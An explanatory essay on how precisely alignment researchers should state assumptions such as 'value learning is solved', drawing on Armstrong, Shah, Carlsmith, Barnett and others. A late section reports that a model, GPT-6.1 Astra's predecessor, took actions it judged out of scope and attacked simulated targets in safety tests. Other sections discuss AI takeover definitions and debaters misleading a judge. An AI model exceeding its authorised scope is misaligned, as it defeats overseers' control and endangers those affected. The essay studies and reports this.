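# How precisely to state assumptions in AI alignment arguments, and when to formalise them

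## What it means to assume an alignment problem solved

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Carroll (2018) surveyed the literature in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* and found no single accepted definition of alignment. One popular definition, from the researcher Paul Christiano, is that a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Both formulations depend on a phrase ("what that person wants", "the user's intentions") that nobody has spelled out for the hard cases.

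Alignment researchers often assume that one unsolved problem is solved so that they can study another. For example, someone who wants to study how to build a machine that acts on human values, but can't define those values, might write "assume we have solved the problem of defining human values". Researchers disagree about how precise such an assumption must be and whether it needs to be stated mathematically. The answer affects how much to trust the arguments that rest on it.

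### Why researchers assume things solved

Researchers assume an alignment problem solved mainly so that they can divide the labour. Alignment consists of several open problems that depend on one another, and a researcher who waited for all the others to be solved would never start. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes a workshop that divided safety research into specification (defining the system's purpose), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbance) and assurance (monitoring and controlling what it does). A robustness researcher studies whether a system keeps to its purpose under disturbance, and so has to assume that someone has specified that purpose.

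Assuming an alignment problem solved leads to arguments of the form "given X, could we do Y?". Such an argument can show how Y depends on X, but not that X is true or that anyone will achieve it. How much it shows about Y depends on what we include in X.

The weak reading of an informal assumption is the least that a listener could take it to grant, and the strong reading is the most. Suppose a town asks whether, given a bridge, an ambulance crew could reach the far bank in ten minutes. "A bridge" might mean a footbridge or a four-lane road with one lane reserved for ambulances. If the crew could make it in time carrying a stretcher over a footbridge, any bridge would be enough. If they couldn't make it even with the reserved lane, no bridge would be. The other two results are much less informative, because success with the reserved lane may depend on the lane, and failure with the footbridge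 leaves open whether the road bridge would be enough.

Suppose the question is whether Y would be true if alignment were solved. A strong reading of "solved" assumes everything a weak reading does and more. A "yes" is therefore most informative when the argument needs only the weak reading, and a "no" is most informative when Y fails even on the strong one. The main risk is that an author reaches a "yes" on the strong reading and readers apply it where only the weak reading holds.

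Some people doubt that "solved" means anything when applied to alignment. The essay *alignment is infinite* compares alignment to mathematics, which has many broadly useful methods but no end, and argues that it is confused to think of alignment as a finite problem that someone could solve. On that view, "assume alignment is solved" describes no possible situation, much like "assume mathematics is finished". The objection is weaker against narrower premises such as "assume we have a definition of human values", though defining human values might be endless too.

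### Value learning and its ambitious form

Value learning means having a machine infer from data what humans want, instead of having people specify it by hand. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, contrasted it with coding values directly into an agent, which he thought very hard. A value learner learns them from its programmers, other people or its surroundings. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the usual reason for preferring value learning. Philosophers can't agree on how to paraphrase "happiness" even in other abstract words, so the prospects for writing it in code are poor. By contrast, machine learning has already succeeded at other tasks too complex to program explicitly, such as beating professionals at Go.

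A thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Petersen retells, illustrates the idea. Bostrom describes some values on paper, puts the paper in an envelope, and gives a machine the goal of realising whatever the envelope describes. The machine doesn't know the contents, so it learns about Bostrom, guesses what he might have written and revises its guesses. Its beliefs about the goal change while the goal stays the same. It also has some reason to behave well in the meantime, since harming people would probably go against what he wrote.

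Even when an argument assumes an alignment problem solved, someone still has to supply the solution or say what would count as one. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complained that existing proposals for value learning, including some elaborate ones, had no satisfactory definition of what the machine was supposed to learn.

Ambitious value learning means learning a full description of what humans care about, good enough for a far more capable system to optimise. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, contrasts it with imitation, in which a machine copies what people do and so can at best match them. Ambitious value learning aims to learn a utility function, which scores possible courses of events from worse to better. A machine that pursued high scores more capably than people can would make the world better for them than they could themselves.

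In *Alignment Newsletter #38* (December 2018), Shah points out that a function suitable for long-term optimisation would somehow have to include answers to questions about the nature of personal identity, population ethics (how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people) and metaphilosophy (how to go about answering philosophical questions). "Assume value learning is solved" could mean assuming that we have such a function, or only that a program can guess which film someone would like to watch.

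### What a perfect utility function leaves undone

According to Shah, giving a machine the right utility function would not complete the work of making it safe. He treats ambitious value learning as a proposed answer only to the specification problem, which is the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system. Actually computing that behaviour is a separate problem, which he considers the whole of AI safety. A specification can therefore be hopelessly impractical, requiring infinite computing power or any number of questions to a human, provided that in theory it determines what the system would do.

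By assuming unlimited data and computing power, Shah can set aside several problems that would probably arise in practice. A real system might act on its utility function before it had finished learning it. It might meet situations unlike those it learned from, where the function was no longer accurate (distributional shift). Its training might also settle on a mediocre solution and fail to reach a better one, either in learning the function or in acting on it. Any of these problems could make the system fail even if the definition had no flaws.

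Shah's assumption of "as much data as one likes" had a weak reading and a strong one, and a careful reader had to ask which he meant. On the weaker reading, the data comes from putting questions to people and watching how they behave in real life. On the stronger, it comes from placing them in arbitrary virtual environments with false memories of how they got there. The reader couldn't see how the weaker reading entitled Shah to ignore distributional shift. Shah replied that he meant the virtual environments, and added a sentence to make this clear.

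The reader then came to doubt the strong reading too. Someone given different life experiences might become a different person, with different values. If so, watching people live through any number of invented lives would not produce one complete and consistent utility function. Shah said he had no plans to tackle this objection, and that anyone who accepted it had good reason to give up on every framework in which an AI optimises a utility function, not just ambitious value learning.

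Another obstacle, which more behavioural data alone would not remove, is that people make systematic mistakes. A machine that infers their wants directly from their choices will learn the mistakes as wants. Sotala cites an experiment in which children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they would get the treats on the tray they had *not* pointed at. Three-year-olds frequently pointed at the five. They surely didn't want two treats, but a thousand more rounds of pointing would fit that theory as well as the sensible one, that they wanted five and couldn't help pointing at the bigger pile. To choose between the theories, a machine needs some prior assumption about how children make mistakes. *Alignment Newsletter #38* mentions a similar impossibility result, that behaviour doesn't determine what a person wants without further assumptions about how the person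 errs.

This negative answer is useful because it shows that the difficulty doesn't come from a shortage of data or computing power. Shah assumed the learner had unlimited amounts of both, and the difficulty remained.

### Definition and implementation

The definition problem is how to specify what "what humans want" refers to. The implementation problem is how to build a system that reliably acts on that definition. Shah's specification problem is close to the definition problem, although he frames it in terms of how the AI should behave rather than human values as such. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* draws a similar distinction between understanding a user's intentions and robustly achieving them, and requires an agent to do both.

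In Bostrom's story, the paper in the envelope answers the definition problem, at least if it is clearly written. The implementation problem is to build a machine that will guess well what the paper says and act on its guesses without doing something terrible along the way. The two problems look separate here because the envelope is a physical object and the machine can't change what is already written inside. Human values aren't fixed in this way, and it is disputed whether the problems are still separate when the machine can influence the people it learns from.

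### Debate

Debate, the proposal that set off the argument of 2018, is a training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge to help the judge decide questions too hard to settle alone. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how the judge reports a degree of confidence and the debaters learn by reinforcement, with rewards and penalties shaping their later behaviour. If the judge is 75 per cent confident in answer A, the debater who argued for A gets a small reward and its opponent a small penalty. Training systems to win in this way might seem to encourage persuasive lying. As a safeguard, debaters can, and should, back factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. In *My use of the phrase "Super-Human Feedback"*, the machine learning researcher David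 Krueger groups debate with the related proposals of amplification and recursive reward modelling, because all three aim to do better than a single unaided human at giving feedback about that human's own intentions. The debate procedure does not establish whether the judge's verdict, even a well-informed one, is what people really want, so anyone who hopes to test debate has a motive for assuming that it is.

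### Vague, precise and formal

A statement can be precise without being formalised, and vice versa, though people who argue about how to state assumptions tend to confuse the two. A statement, in words or symbols, is precise if one can tell whether it covers each case relevant to the argument. Formalising an idea means expressing it in mathematical definitions from which one can prove results.

Legal rules can be precise enough in plain words, without mathematics. Sotala recalls that American law traditionally gave a landowner control of everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Once there were aeroplanes, it had to be decided whether a farmer could forbid an airliner to cross his fields. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. As Sotala reports it, the new rule was only that ownership reached a limited distance upwards,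 which was precise enough for a transcontinental flight but probably too vague for a kite. How precise a statement needs to be depends on which cases will come up in the argument.

Mathematical notation, for its part, doesn't guarantee precision. Petersen sets out a design that Bostrom favours, in which the machine keeps a large stock of candidate utility functions and weighs each by its confidence that the candidate is the right one: 3 per cent for the first, say, 17 per cent for the next, and so on. The value it puts on a possible world *w* is

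Û(*w*) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(*w*) · P(ν(Uᵢ) | *w*)

Here Uᵢ(*w*) is the score that candidate *i* gives to *w*, and ν(Uᵢ) is the claim that this candidate is the correct one. P is the probability the machine assigns to that claim, supposing that *w* is the actual world. The formula is mathematically sound, but how precise it is depends on what makes a candidate "correct". It is definite if ν means "matches what Bostrom wrote in the envelope", but if ν means "matches human values", it is still as vague as that phrase. Petersen makes much the same complaint, that the design pushes much of the problem back a step.

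A formal, precise definition can still fail to capture the concept it is meant to define. In standard utility theory, a preference is essentially a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and returns that person's choice among some options. Economists have found this definition very useful, but Sotala thinks it fails as a definition of human values. One of his reasons is that it records what a drug addict chooses but not the conflict between desiring the drug and desiring not to desire it.

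### The exchange of December 2018

Krueger ran a session on debate at an AI safety unconference, a meeting where the participants set the programme. He wanted to find experiments that would show whether methods like debate could produce aligned systems. He suggested that everyone assume the problem of defining human values had been solved, and he wanted to know whether debate could then safely implement the definition.

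On 11 December Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on value learning for some years, published a post objecting to Krueger's premise. He argued that assuming the problem solved could mean assuming almost nothing, or assuming most of the implementation as well, and that one has to say precisely which. Shah replied in a comment that the point applied well to communication but much less to private thought. Speaking only for himself, he said he usually knows what he means by an assumption when he is thinking privately. Krueger also replied, saying that the definition of human values was mostly separate from what he had wanted to discuss.

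In a short, friendly exchange, Armstrong argued that one should make an assumption precise before drawing anything from it, while Shah argued that researchers can rely on intuition until they have an insight worth communicating or making rigorous. Other people in the field go further than Armstrong and hold that alignment needs correct mathematical definitions, because a definition that is slightly off will fail once a powerful system optimises hard against it. Others think early formalisation misleads, since a tidy formula can draw attention away from the muddled concept it was meant to capture. They can still agree with Armstrong, who asked for precision but would have accepted it in plain words.

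## The view that an assumption should be made precise before it is used

Armstrong (2018) thought that people who say "assume we've solved X" often don't know how much they have assumed. *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y* shows why with an imagined scene set in 1933. The physicist Leó Szilárd has just thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. Some worried researchers assume that the issue of chain reactions has been solved in practice, and ask whether anyone could then build a bomb.

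The researchers might mean that they have detailed plans for a working bomb, with all the calculations, and that a rich industrial state could build it. In that case the answer is yes, but only because they have already assumed that someone can build the bomb. Or they might mean only that some collection of matter supports a chain reaction. Armstrong calls this second assumption almost completely useless. The researchers would still have to find out which matter, how much of it and how to set it off, just as if they had assumed nothing.

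Any argument of the form "given X, could we do Y?" therefore faces a dilemma. On the weak reading, X doesn't yield Y, and on the strong reading, X already includes Y or most of the work needed to reach it. Assumptions between the two can still be useful. If Szilárd's colleagues had assumed that they knew the right material and amount, but not how to assemble it, they would have had a real question to work on. Armstrong complains that when people assume a problem is "solved", it is unclear which of these assumptions they are making.

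He found the same problem in Krueger's suggestion about human values. The definition was roughly what people would answer if they could ponder specific questions for thousands of years. But someone could coerce or trick them while they pondered, so the circumstances matter. A definition that leaves trickery vague doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a debating AI tricks its judge, and one that states what trickery is has already solved much of the implementation problem.

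### Sliding between the readings

The dilemma does most damage when someone uses both readings in one argument, for example:

- If value learning is solved, a powerful AI can safely pursue human values.
- Value learning is solved, because programs can learn from examples what people want.
- So a powerful AI can safely pursue human values.

The first line is plausible only if "solved" means that the machine will act on what it has learned and has learned it well enough to pursue it hard. The second line is plausible only if "solved" means much less. This is equivocation, the fallacy of changing a term's meaning partway through an argument that needs it to stay the same.

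The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) describes a wider pattern of the same kind in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*. He calls an ambiguous statement a "Troll's Truism" if it has one sense that is trivially true and another that is exciting but false. One of his examples is the title of Berger and Luckmann's book *The Social Construction of Reality*. According to Shackel, they say early on that they mean the construction of beliefs, which is much less surprising.

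A Troll's Truism is the simplest case of what Shackel calls a motte-and-bailey doctrine. In a medieval castle, the bailey was the pleasant land inside the ditch, and the motte was the dank stone tower people retreated to under attack. People who hold such a doctrine make an exciting claim, retreat to a dull one when criticised, and return to the exciting one once the critic has gone. For example, someone could draw conclusions from the strong reading of "assume value learning is solved" and, if a critic objects that this is an enormous assumption, reply that they only meant that humans want something.

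Unlike Shackel, Armstrong doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty, and the slide between the strong and weak readings can happen without it. The slide can also involve more than one speaker. Shackel has since stressed that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims, not a fallacy in one person's argument, so different people can defend different parts of it. In alignment, one researcher might carefully derive a result from the strong reading of an assumption, and another might announce years later that the assumption has come true, meaning the weak reading.

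Shackel's treatment of Michel Foucault suggests a way to catch a shift in a term's meaning during an argument. He takes passages in which Foucault makes striking claims about truth and replaces the word "truth" with Foucault's own definition, which concerns procedures for producing statements. The claims become mundane observations about institutions. One can likewise replace every occurrence of "value learning is solved" with a single explicit reading and check whether the argument still works.

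### Five readings of "value learning is solved"

At least four difficulties might remain after someone declares value learning solved. An AI might get the answers it prefers by tricking the people it consults. Finding out what people want might take far too long. The concepts people use to say what they want might stop fitting the world, as "the space above my land" did once there were aeroplanes. And a machine might know what people want without being motivated to provide it. The table lists five readings of "value learning is solved", from weakest to strongest, and shows how each affects these difficulties and Krueger's question about debate.

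| Reading | Trickery | Speed | Changing concepts | Motivation | Could debate implement it safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fact about what humans want | Open | Open | Open | Open | Untouched |
| An idealised deliberation defines it | Open unless the definition fixes the conditions | Open | Left to the deliberators | Open | Open, but hard to pin down |
| An algorithm would compute it in a decade | Settled for the algorithm, open for the debate | Open | Settled for the algorithm | Open | Open, with a definite test |
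| A machine can query it quickly | Open only about facts | Settled | Settled | Open | Mostly trivial |
| A machine acts on it | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled | Trivial |

Assuming only that there is a fact about what humans want is like assuming only that some lump of matter would sustain a chain reaction. The assumption rules out the possibility that "what humans want" refers to nothing, but it gives someone planning an experiment on debate no reason to change any step.

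In his reply to Armstrong, Krueger proposed something close to an idealised deliberation. He suggested assuming that what a person would conclude after deliberating indefinitely is a good definition of what they want, and then asking whether methods like debate approximate it well and safely. If an AI flatters the person into changing their mind during this deliberation, the definition has to settle whether their conclusion still counts. Otherwise we can't tell whether a debater who flatters the judge makes debate a worse approximation.

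Whoever wrote the algorithm has already had to decide what happens in cases like this. A debater tricks the judge, in the relevant sense, if it moves the judge away from the answer the algorithm would give. Someone could spend a decade running the algorithm on one question and compare the result with the verdict of a debate. Nobody knows in advance whether the two would match, so the question is worth asking.

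If a machine can quickly look up what people want, nobody needs a debate to find that out. A debate might still help with facts. The machine could look up how bad it would be for a dam to burst, but not whether a particular dam will burst, and a debater might lie about the dam's concrete. If we assume instead that the machine already acts on what people want, debate isn't needed even for facts.

Armstrong's extreme case falls between the two strongest readings. He imagines X as computer code that resolves the contradictions within humans, changes in population, the question of what an agent is, and all other subtleties. He says the question then reduces to "can the AI run code?". But a machine could run a program that scores outcomes and do nothing about the scores. The step from running the code to acting on it would have seemed small to anyone who pictured an AI as a general-purpose maximiser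 that would pursue whatever function its makers plugged in, but without that picture the step is large.

### Armstrong's two remedies

Armstrong's first remedy is to assume something specific. His example is an algorithm A that would take ten years to run and then output whatever conclusion people would reach by debating for a thousand years. Two separate questions remain: whether anyone can approximate A's output quickly enough for it to be useful, and whether the outcome of such a long debate is a good definition of human values. The second question is as vague as ever because it leaves "human values" undefined. But researchers can work on the first without answering the second, and they know which part of the problem they have postponed.

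The other remedy, for people who have no full definition, is to assume only the properties they feel sure of. Armstrong suggests assuming that most human values count "the total extinction of the all intelligent beings throughout the cosmos" as undesirable, and then arguing about whether debate would lead to that outcome. A smaller assumption would be that telling us informative truths is compatible with our values, and one could then check whether an AI trained by debate would tell us such truths.

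Failing such a test would be strong evidence against a method. If debate led to extinction, it would fail under every plausible definition of human values, so nobody would need to choose among them. Passing would show much less, because an AI could leave everyone alive and still do many things that people hate. The example about truth needs more care than the one about extinction, because a debater could say only true and informative things and still mislead by choosing which ones to say.

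One commenter wondered whether Krueger needed the assumption at all. The commenter thought that if two AIs are trying to convince a human audience, the important question is what we can deduce about any AI that beats all others. Dropping the assumption would avoid its ambiguity, though someone would still have to say which properties of the winner would make it safe. Armstrong thought it useful to separate defining what we want from approximating it, but held that nobody can yet separate them fully.

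### Carlsmith's definition of a solution

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to do for the whole field what Armstrong asked of a single premise. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he calls the usual standard "quite hazy". When he first read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, he came away with the impression that solving alignment meant learning to build systems to which we would happily hand almost any amount of power. He now thinks this is the wrong standard. On his definition, people have solved the problem if they have:

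- avoided a bad form of AI takeover, meaning one flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of the designers and users;
- built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agents, which plan over long periods and are vastly better than humans at a very broad range of tasks;
- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as an end to disease;
- become able to get a significant portion of those benefits from those agents in particular.

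Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding or handling it. If nobody builds superintelligent agents and no takeover happens, people have avoided the problem, and he thinks this is our situation now. If they build the agents and prevent a takeover, they have handled it, even if they keep the agents in a secure box and get nothing useful out of them. They have solved it only if they can also get something worthwhile from the agents.

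He considered a stricter definition, under which people could get an agent to perform any task it was capable of. He allowed that this might fit common usage better, but thought it a higher standard than we need. He also rejected the minimal goal of building an AI that could perform one technically extreme feat with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, because he wanted to describe a fuller solution.

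Carlsmith's definition doesn't require the agents to share human values. People might control them and get good work out of them without having taught them any values. So someone who assumes alignment is solved in his sense can't conclude that value learning has been solved, though they probably could under the standard he started with.

One reader was still confused, having hoped for unambiguous definitions of "alignment", "takeover" and "disempowered". The reader described a case in which AIs gain legal rights, join human society and, over time, lawfully acquire most of the wealth, political power and status. Humans continue to thrive, and most of the AIs have goals that humans would find alien. The reader asked whether this would be a takeover.

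Carlsmith answered that the case was underspecified. He would call it a takeover if AIs not descended from humans ended up with most of the power, but whether it was bad would depend partly on how valuable the resulting future was. He added that the reader's comments were pushing him towards counting only uncooperative takeovers, which would have made the last question unnecessary. His definition had seemed clear enough for the cases he had discussed, but this one required him to choose between two versions of it.

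### When to stop

If each definition contains terms that need defining in turn, Armstrong's advice needs a stopping point. A natural one is when the question at hand is settled. For an argument from X to Y, that happens when every remaining reading of X gives the same answer about Y, so there is no point in choosing between them.

Carlsmith's exchange with his reader illustrates the rule. If someone asks whether solving alignment in his sense guarantees AIs that share our values, the answer is no whether or not a lawful transfer of power counts as a takeover, so they don't need to make "takeover" more precise. If they ask whether it guarantees that humans stay in charge, the answer depends on whether such a transfer counts, so they have to choose a definition.

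In an earlier case, Sotala complained in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had conflated two claims. The first, which he calls the Indifference Thesis, is that an AI with no hostile goals can be dangerous simply because it doesn't care about some of the things we care about. The second, the Difficulty Thesis, is that getting AIs to care about human values in the right way is so hard that we may fail even if we take strong precautions. Sotala thought the paper's examples supported only the first.

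A common example was an AI that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Sotala had come to accept Richard Loosemore's objection that an AI which misread its instructions so badly would have failed much earlier tests, where it might, for example, have written a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one. Sotala had also learned that programs trained on fairly simple language tasks learn a good deal of the world's complexity as a side effect. He therefore weakened his claim to a Weak Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalise correctly than most other concepts, and that otherwise intelligent systems might therefore act against them.

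A commenter asked Sotala whether he meant the values of one human, of seven billion, or some aggregate. He answered that he generally meant values that the vast majority of people could agree on. He couldn't say what these were, but thought most civilisations would reject being wiped out or having their brains arbitrarily reprogrammed. This answer is much the same as Armstrong's second remedy. Sotala also doubted that it made sense to work on combining everyone's values while it was unclear whether an AI could share even one person's.

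By the stopping rule, Sotala could leave the matter there if one person's values are already harder to learn than most concepts. But the commenter was right to ask, because if the difficulty comes only from combining billions of people's values, the thesis is true on one reading and false on another.

The rule has weaknesses. We can check only the readings we have thought of, and Carlsmith's reader produced a case he hadn't covered. We can also settle a question too easily by strengthening X until it includes Y, as happened with the bomb plans, so we have to add that the assumption mustn't contain the answer. And a statement precise enough for one question may not be precise enough for a later one. People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given use, face the same problem when the use changes.

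### Whether GPT-4 had learned human values

In 2023 a dispute broke out over whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had learned human values, a question that earlier writers had not had to settle. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. The question mattered because people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among them Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had argued for years that alignment was very hard, partly because human values are complex.

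Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguished three things a machine might do. It might understand human values internally, in a way people can't access. It might provide a function that people can query about the value of any outcome. Or it might care about human values, in the sense of trying to bring about what they recommend. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never thought understanding was the whole problem. But he argued that MIRI had expected the function to be hard to specify, and that GPT-4 was on its way to providing one about as good as an average human's judgement. He concluded that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

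He went back to their writing for evidence. In his 2016 paper on value learning, Soares warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI and distinguished getting the objective right from making the machine pursue it.

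Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He said the hard part was getting a goal into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values mattered because it made that goal larger and easier to get wrong. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett protested that he had never said Yudkowsky thought prediction would be hard, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be answering someone else.

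Another reader suggested that Barnett might mean that if a machine can ask GPT-4 what is good, a very short piece of code is enough to point at human values, so the complexity no longer has to go into the goal. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary. A critic objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and nobody thinks that solves part of alignment. Others replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model built into the system could follow its reasoning as it went. The participants really disagreed about how much an answer on demand would help, but it took them some time to reach that question.

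On the fourth of the five readings, the machine gives access to the result of an idealised deliberation. Anyone can query GPT-4 quickly, but it gives access to something like ordinary present-day opinion. Barnett's definition contains a similar gap. He describes the problem as specifying a function that a machine could optimise safely, but counts a solution as adequate if it is about as good as humans. It isn't obvious that a function of that quality would be safe for a far more capable system to optimise. Barnett anticipated this objection and thought the higher standard unreasonable. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes refers to capturing the judgements that "you would make", which suggests an ordinary person's judgements. He had a fair case about that essay, but what the essay meant doesn't settle whether the lower standard is enough for safety.

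Good behaviour also doesn't show that someone has learned values in the sense of caring about them. Sotala recalls a person high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed, until rather late in life, that people who were hurt cried only as a deliberate way to win sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, despite badly misunderstanding what other people were feeling, and discovered the mistake only when a romantic partner was crying in their arms.

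A model that can report people's ordinary value judgements has learned human values in one sense. That doesn't mean it has learned what people would want after long reflection, or that it will act on the judgements it reports. Someone applying a result derived from "assume value learning is solved" to GPT-4 would first need to know which of these senses the derivation used.

A year later Barnett stood by the content of the post but wrote that he had been "too careless" with his language, and that readers had misinterpreted the post in a predictable direction. This partly supports Armstrong's advice. But Barnett had distinguished understanding from a usable function, explained the distinction in a long footnote, and stated which view he wasn't attributing to MIRI, and some readers still misread him. One reviewer blamed the post's confrontational tone for the lack of progress. People who have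 had an argument many times before may not notice a new distinction, even when it is stated precisely.

### Knowing the limits and exceeding them

By 2026 the difference between reporting what people want and acting on it had become a practical problem. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

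The UK's AI Security Institute had meanwhile tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. In some tests, testers told the model that anything not listed as in scope was out of bounds. This instruction was precise enough to settle every case, but the model still violated it by attacking simulated targets.

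These findings count against treating a model's knowledge of what people want as evidence that it will comply. They don't refute Barnett, who distinguished knowing what people want from caring about it, and who claimed that language models usually do what users mean. The tests took place in a simulation with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, and the institute noted that the model's awareness of this might have affected what it did. The model's stated reasons also varied, and sometimes it reasoned that an action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In those cases, it may have misjudged what its testers wanted, which would make the failure partly one of knowledge and not only of motivation.

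What users want is also complicated. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Jain said it was still difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles. Even "do the task and stay within scope" doesn't specify which obstacles an agent may push through.

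## The view that intuition is enough until there is something to communicate

Shah agreed with Armstrong that speakers should be very precise about their assumptions, because listeners will probably misread an intuitive one, but he disagreed about private thought. When he works on a problem alone, he usually has a fairly detailed model of what he is assuming, and he could say whether the assumption covers a particular problem even without a precise formulation. Producing one would take a lot of work and probably wouldn't improve his thinking much, so he tends to wait until he thinks he has an insight and wants to make the argument rigorous. He thought most research progress happens this way.

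Shah reprinted the reply in his digest of alignment research, the Alignment Newsletter, and added that he didn't know whether the claim held for other people. The claim fits his exchange about "as much data as one likes", where his words were ambiguous but he could tell the reader which meaning he intended.

The same issue of the newsletter has an example of what Shah wants precision for. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had built a mathematical model of "silly rules", such as dress codes, which people enforce although breaking them harms nobody. In the model, an agent gains from staying in a group only if more than half of the bystanders would punish someone who broke an important rule. Important rules come up too rarely for agents to learn quickly whether this is the case. Silly rules give them more chances to see who punishes, though punishing leaves the punishers somewhat worse off.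 Shah liked the paper and saw the model as a clear, precise way to communicate an effect, rather than something meant to track reality closely.

But the model was useful for more than communication. When punishers become too rare for a group to be worth joining, the group breaks up sooner if it has many silly rules, because its members notice the shortage sooner. Someone could have guessed this from the informal idea, but the equations and simulations made it much harder to miss. If precision sometimes produces insights, a researcher who waits for an insight before being precise will miss some.

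In another issue, *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*, Shah gave a reason for trusting intuition. He was discussing a project by the research organisation Ought on whether people could solve hard problems by breaking them into small explicit steps. Expert Go players don't work like that, and matching them by explicit steps would take a very long time. Shah wrote that well-honed human intuition beats short explicit reasoning "almost always". He suggested that intuition might itself be built from explicit reasoning, as a person works something out slowly, learns to reach the same answer at a glance, and then uses that quick judgement as a single step in further slow reasoning.

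If Shah is right about this, a researcher asked to spell out an intuition has to explain years of work, and the intuition is only as good as the corrections that went into it. Go players learn from misjudging a position because they lose the game, but someone may never find out that they misjudged what the assumption "value learning is solved" would give a superintelligent machine.

### Tao's three stages

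Mathematicians hold finished arguments to unusually strict standards, but many say they don't think in finished arguments. The mathematician Terence Tao divides a mathematical education into three stages. In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn from examples and hand-waving, and calculus is taught as slopes and areas. In the rigorous stage, usually in the later undergraduate and early graduate years, they relearn calculus with exact definitions and manipulate abstract objects without worrying much about what they mean. In the post-rigorous stage, they are comfortable with the foundations and return to their early intuitions to refine them. *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a commentary on a philosophy blog, places this last stage, ideally, at the end of graduate study.

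Several passages in Tao's older advice page, *On requests for career advice*, could support Shah's view. Tao regrets that students who learn rigour often discard their intuition and can then work only at a formal level. He thinks rigour should destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition. He also observes that the exact statement of a lemma is often unclear until one has proved it. Until then, he advises asking how one would use the lemma, which of its features matter, and whether a weaker one would be enough. A researcher who leaves an assumption rough while testing whether it is useful is doing much the same.

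On the same page, Tao asks for more than Shah does. He says that people who think they understand a piece of mathematics should be able to back that up with at least a written sketch of how it goes. He doesn't believe in dreaming up grand ideas and leaving the details to others.

The order of Tao's stages also limits how much they support Shah, because the intuition Tao recommends relying on comes only after the rigorous stage. Alignment researchers can have this kind of intuition about some premises. For example, someone trained in statistics who assumes unlimited data has worked through many theorems about what more data does and doesn't fix. But nobody has had equivalent training in human values, because there is no rigorous theory of them. A researcher's sense of what "the definition of human values" includes may be closer to a first-year student's sense of what "continuous" includes,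 which is usually good enough for textbook curves but wrong about stranger ones.

### Thurston on holding and passing on an idea

The geometer William Thurston gave a fuller account of how mathematicians think in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, an essay he wrote partly in response to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn's article on speculation and rigour. He takes the derivative as an example. One can think of it as a ratio of infinitesimal changes, a set of rules for manipulating symbols, the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, what one sees under an ever stronger microscope, or the logical definition with ε and δ. Thurston remembers absorbing each of these as something new and spending effort on reconciling it with the others. He says the differences between these ways of thinking start to disappear once someone translates each into a precise,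 formal definition.

A mathematician's private understanding contains things that a precise statement leaves out. Thurston reports that mathematicians apparently don't rely on formal rules of deduction while thinking, and that excellent ones commonly don't know the standard formal usage of "for all" and "there exists". He puts a lot of effort into listening to his own intuitions and associations, and finds that words, logic and detailed pictures can inhibit them. This supports Shah's view more strongly than anything in Tao does, because it suggests that early precision can hinder thinking as well as take time.

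The essay accidentally illustrates this by misstating the logical definition of the derivative. The usual definition requires that, for every ε, some δ exists such that whenever the change in *x* is smaller than δ, the slope differs from *d* by less than ε. Thurston's version ends with "less than δ". Taken literally, this makes 5 a derivative of the function *f*(*x*) = *x*, whose slope is 1 everywhere, because we can choose δ = 10 and the difference between 1 and 5 is less than 10. The same reasoning makes every other number a derivative of that function too. A mathematician who already understands derivatives will correct the slip easily, perhaps without noticing it, but a student who has only the formula will be stuck.

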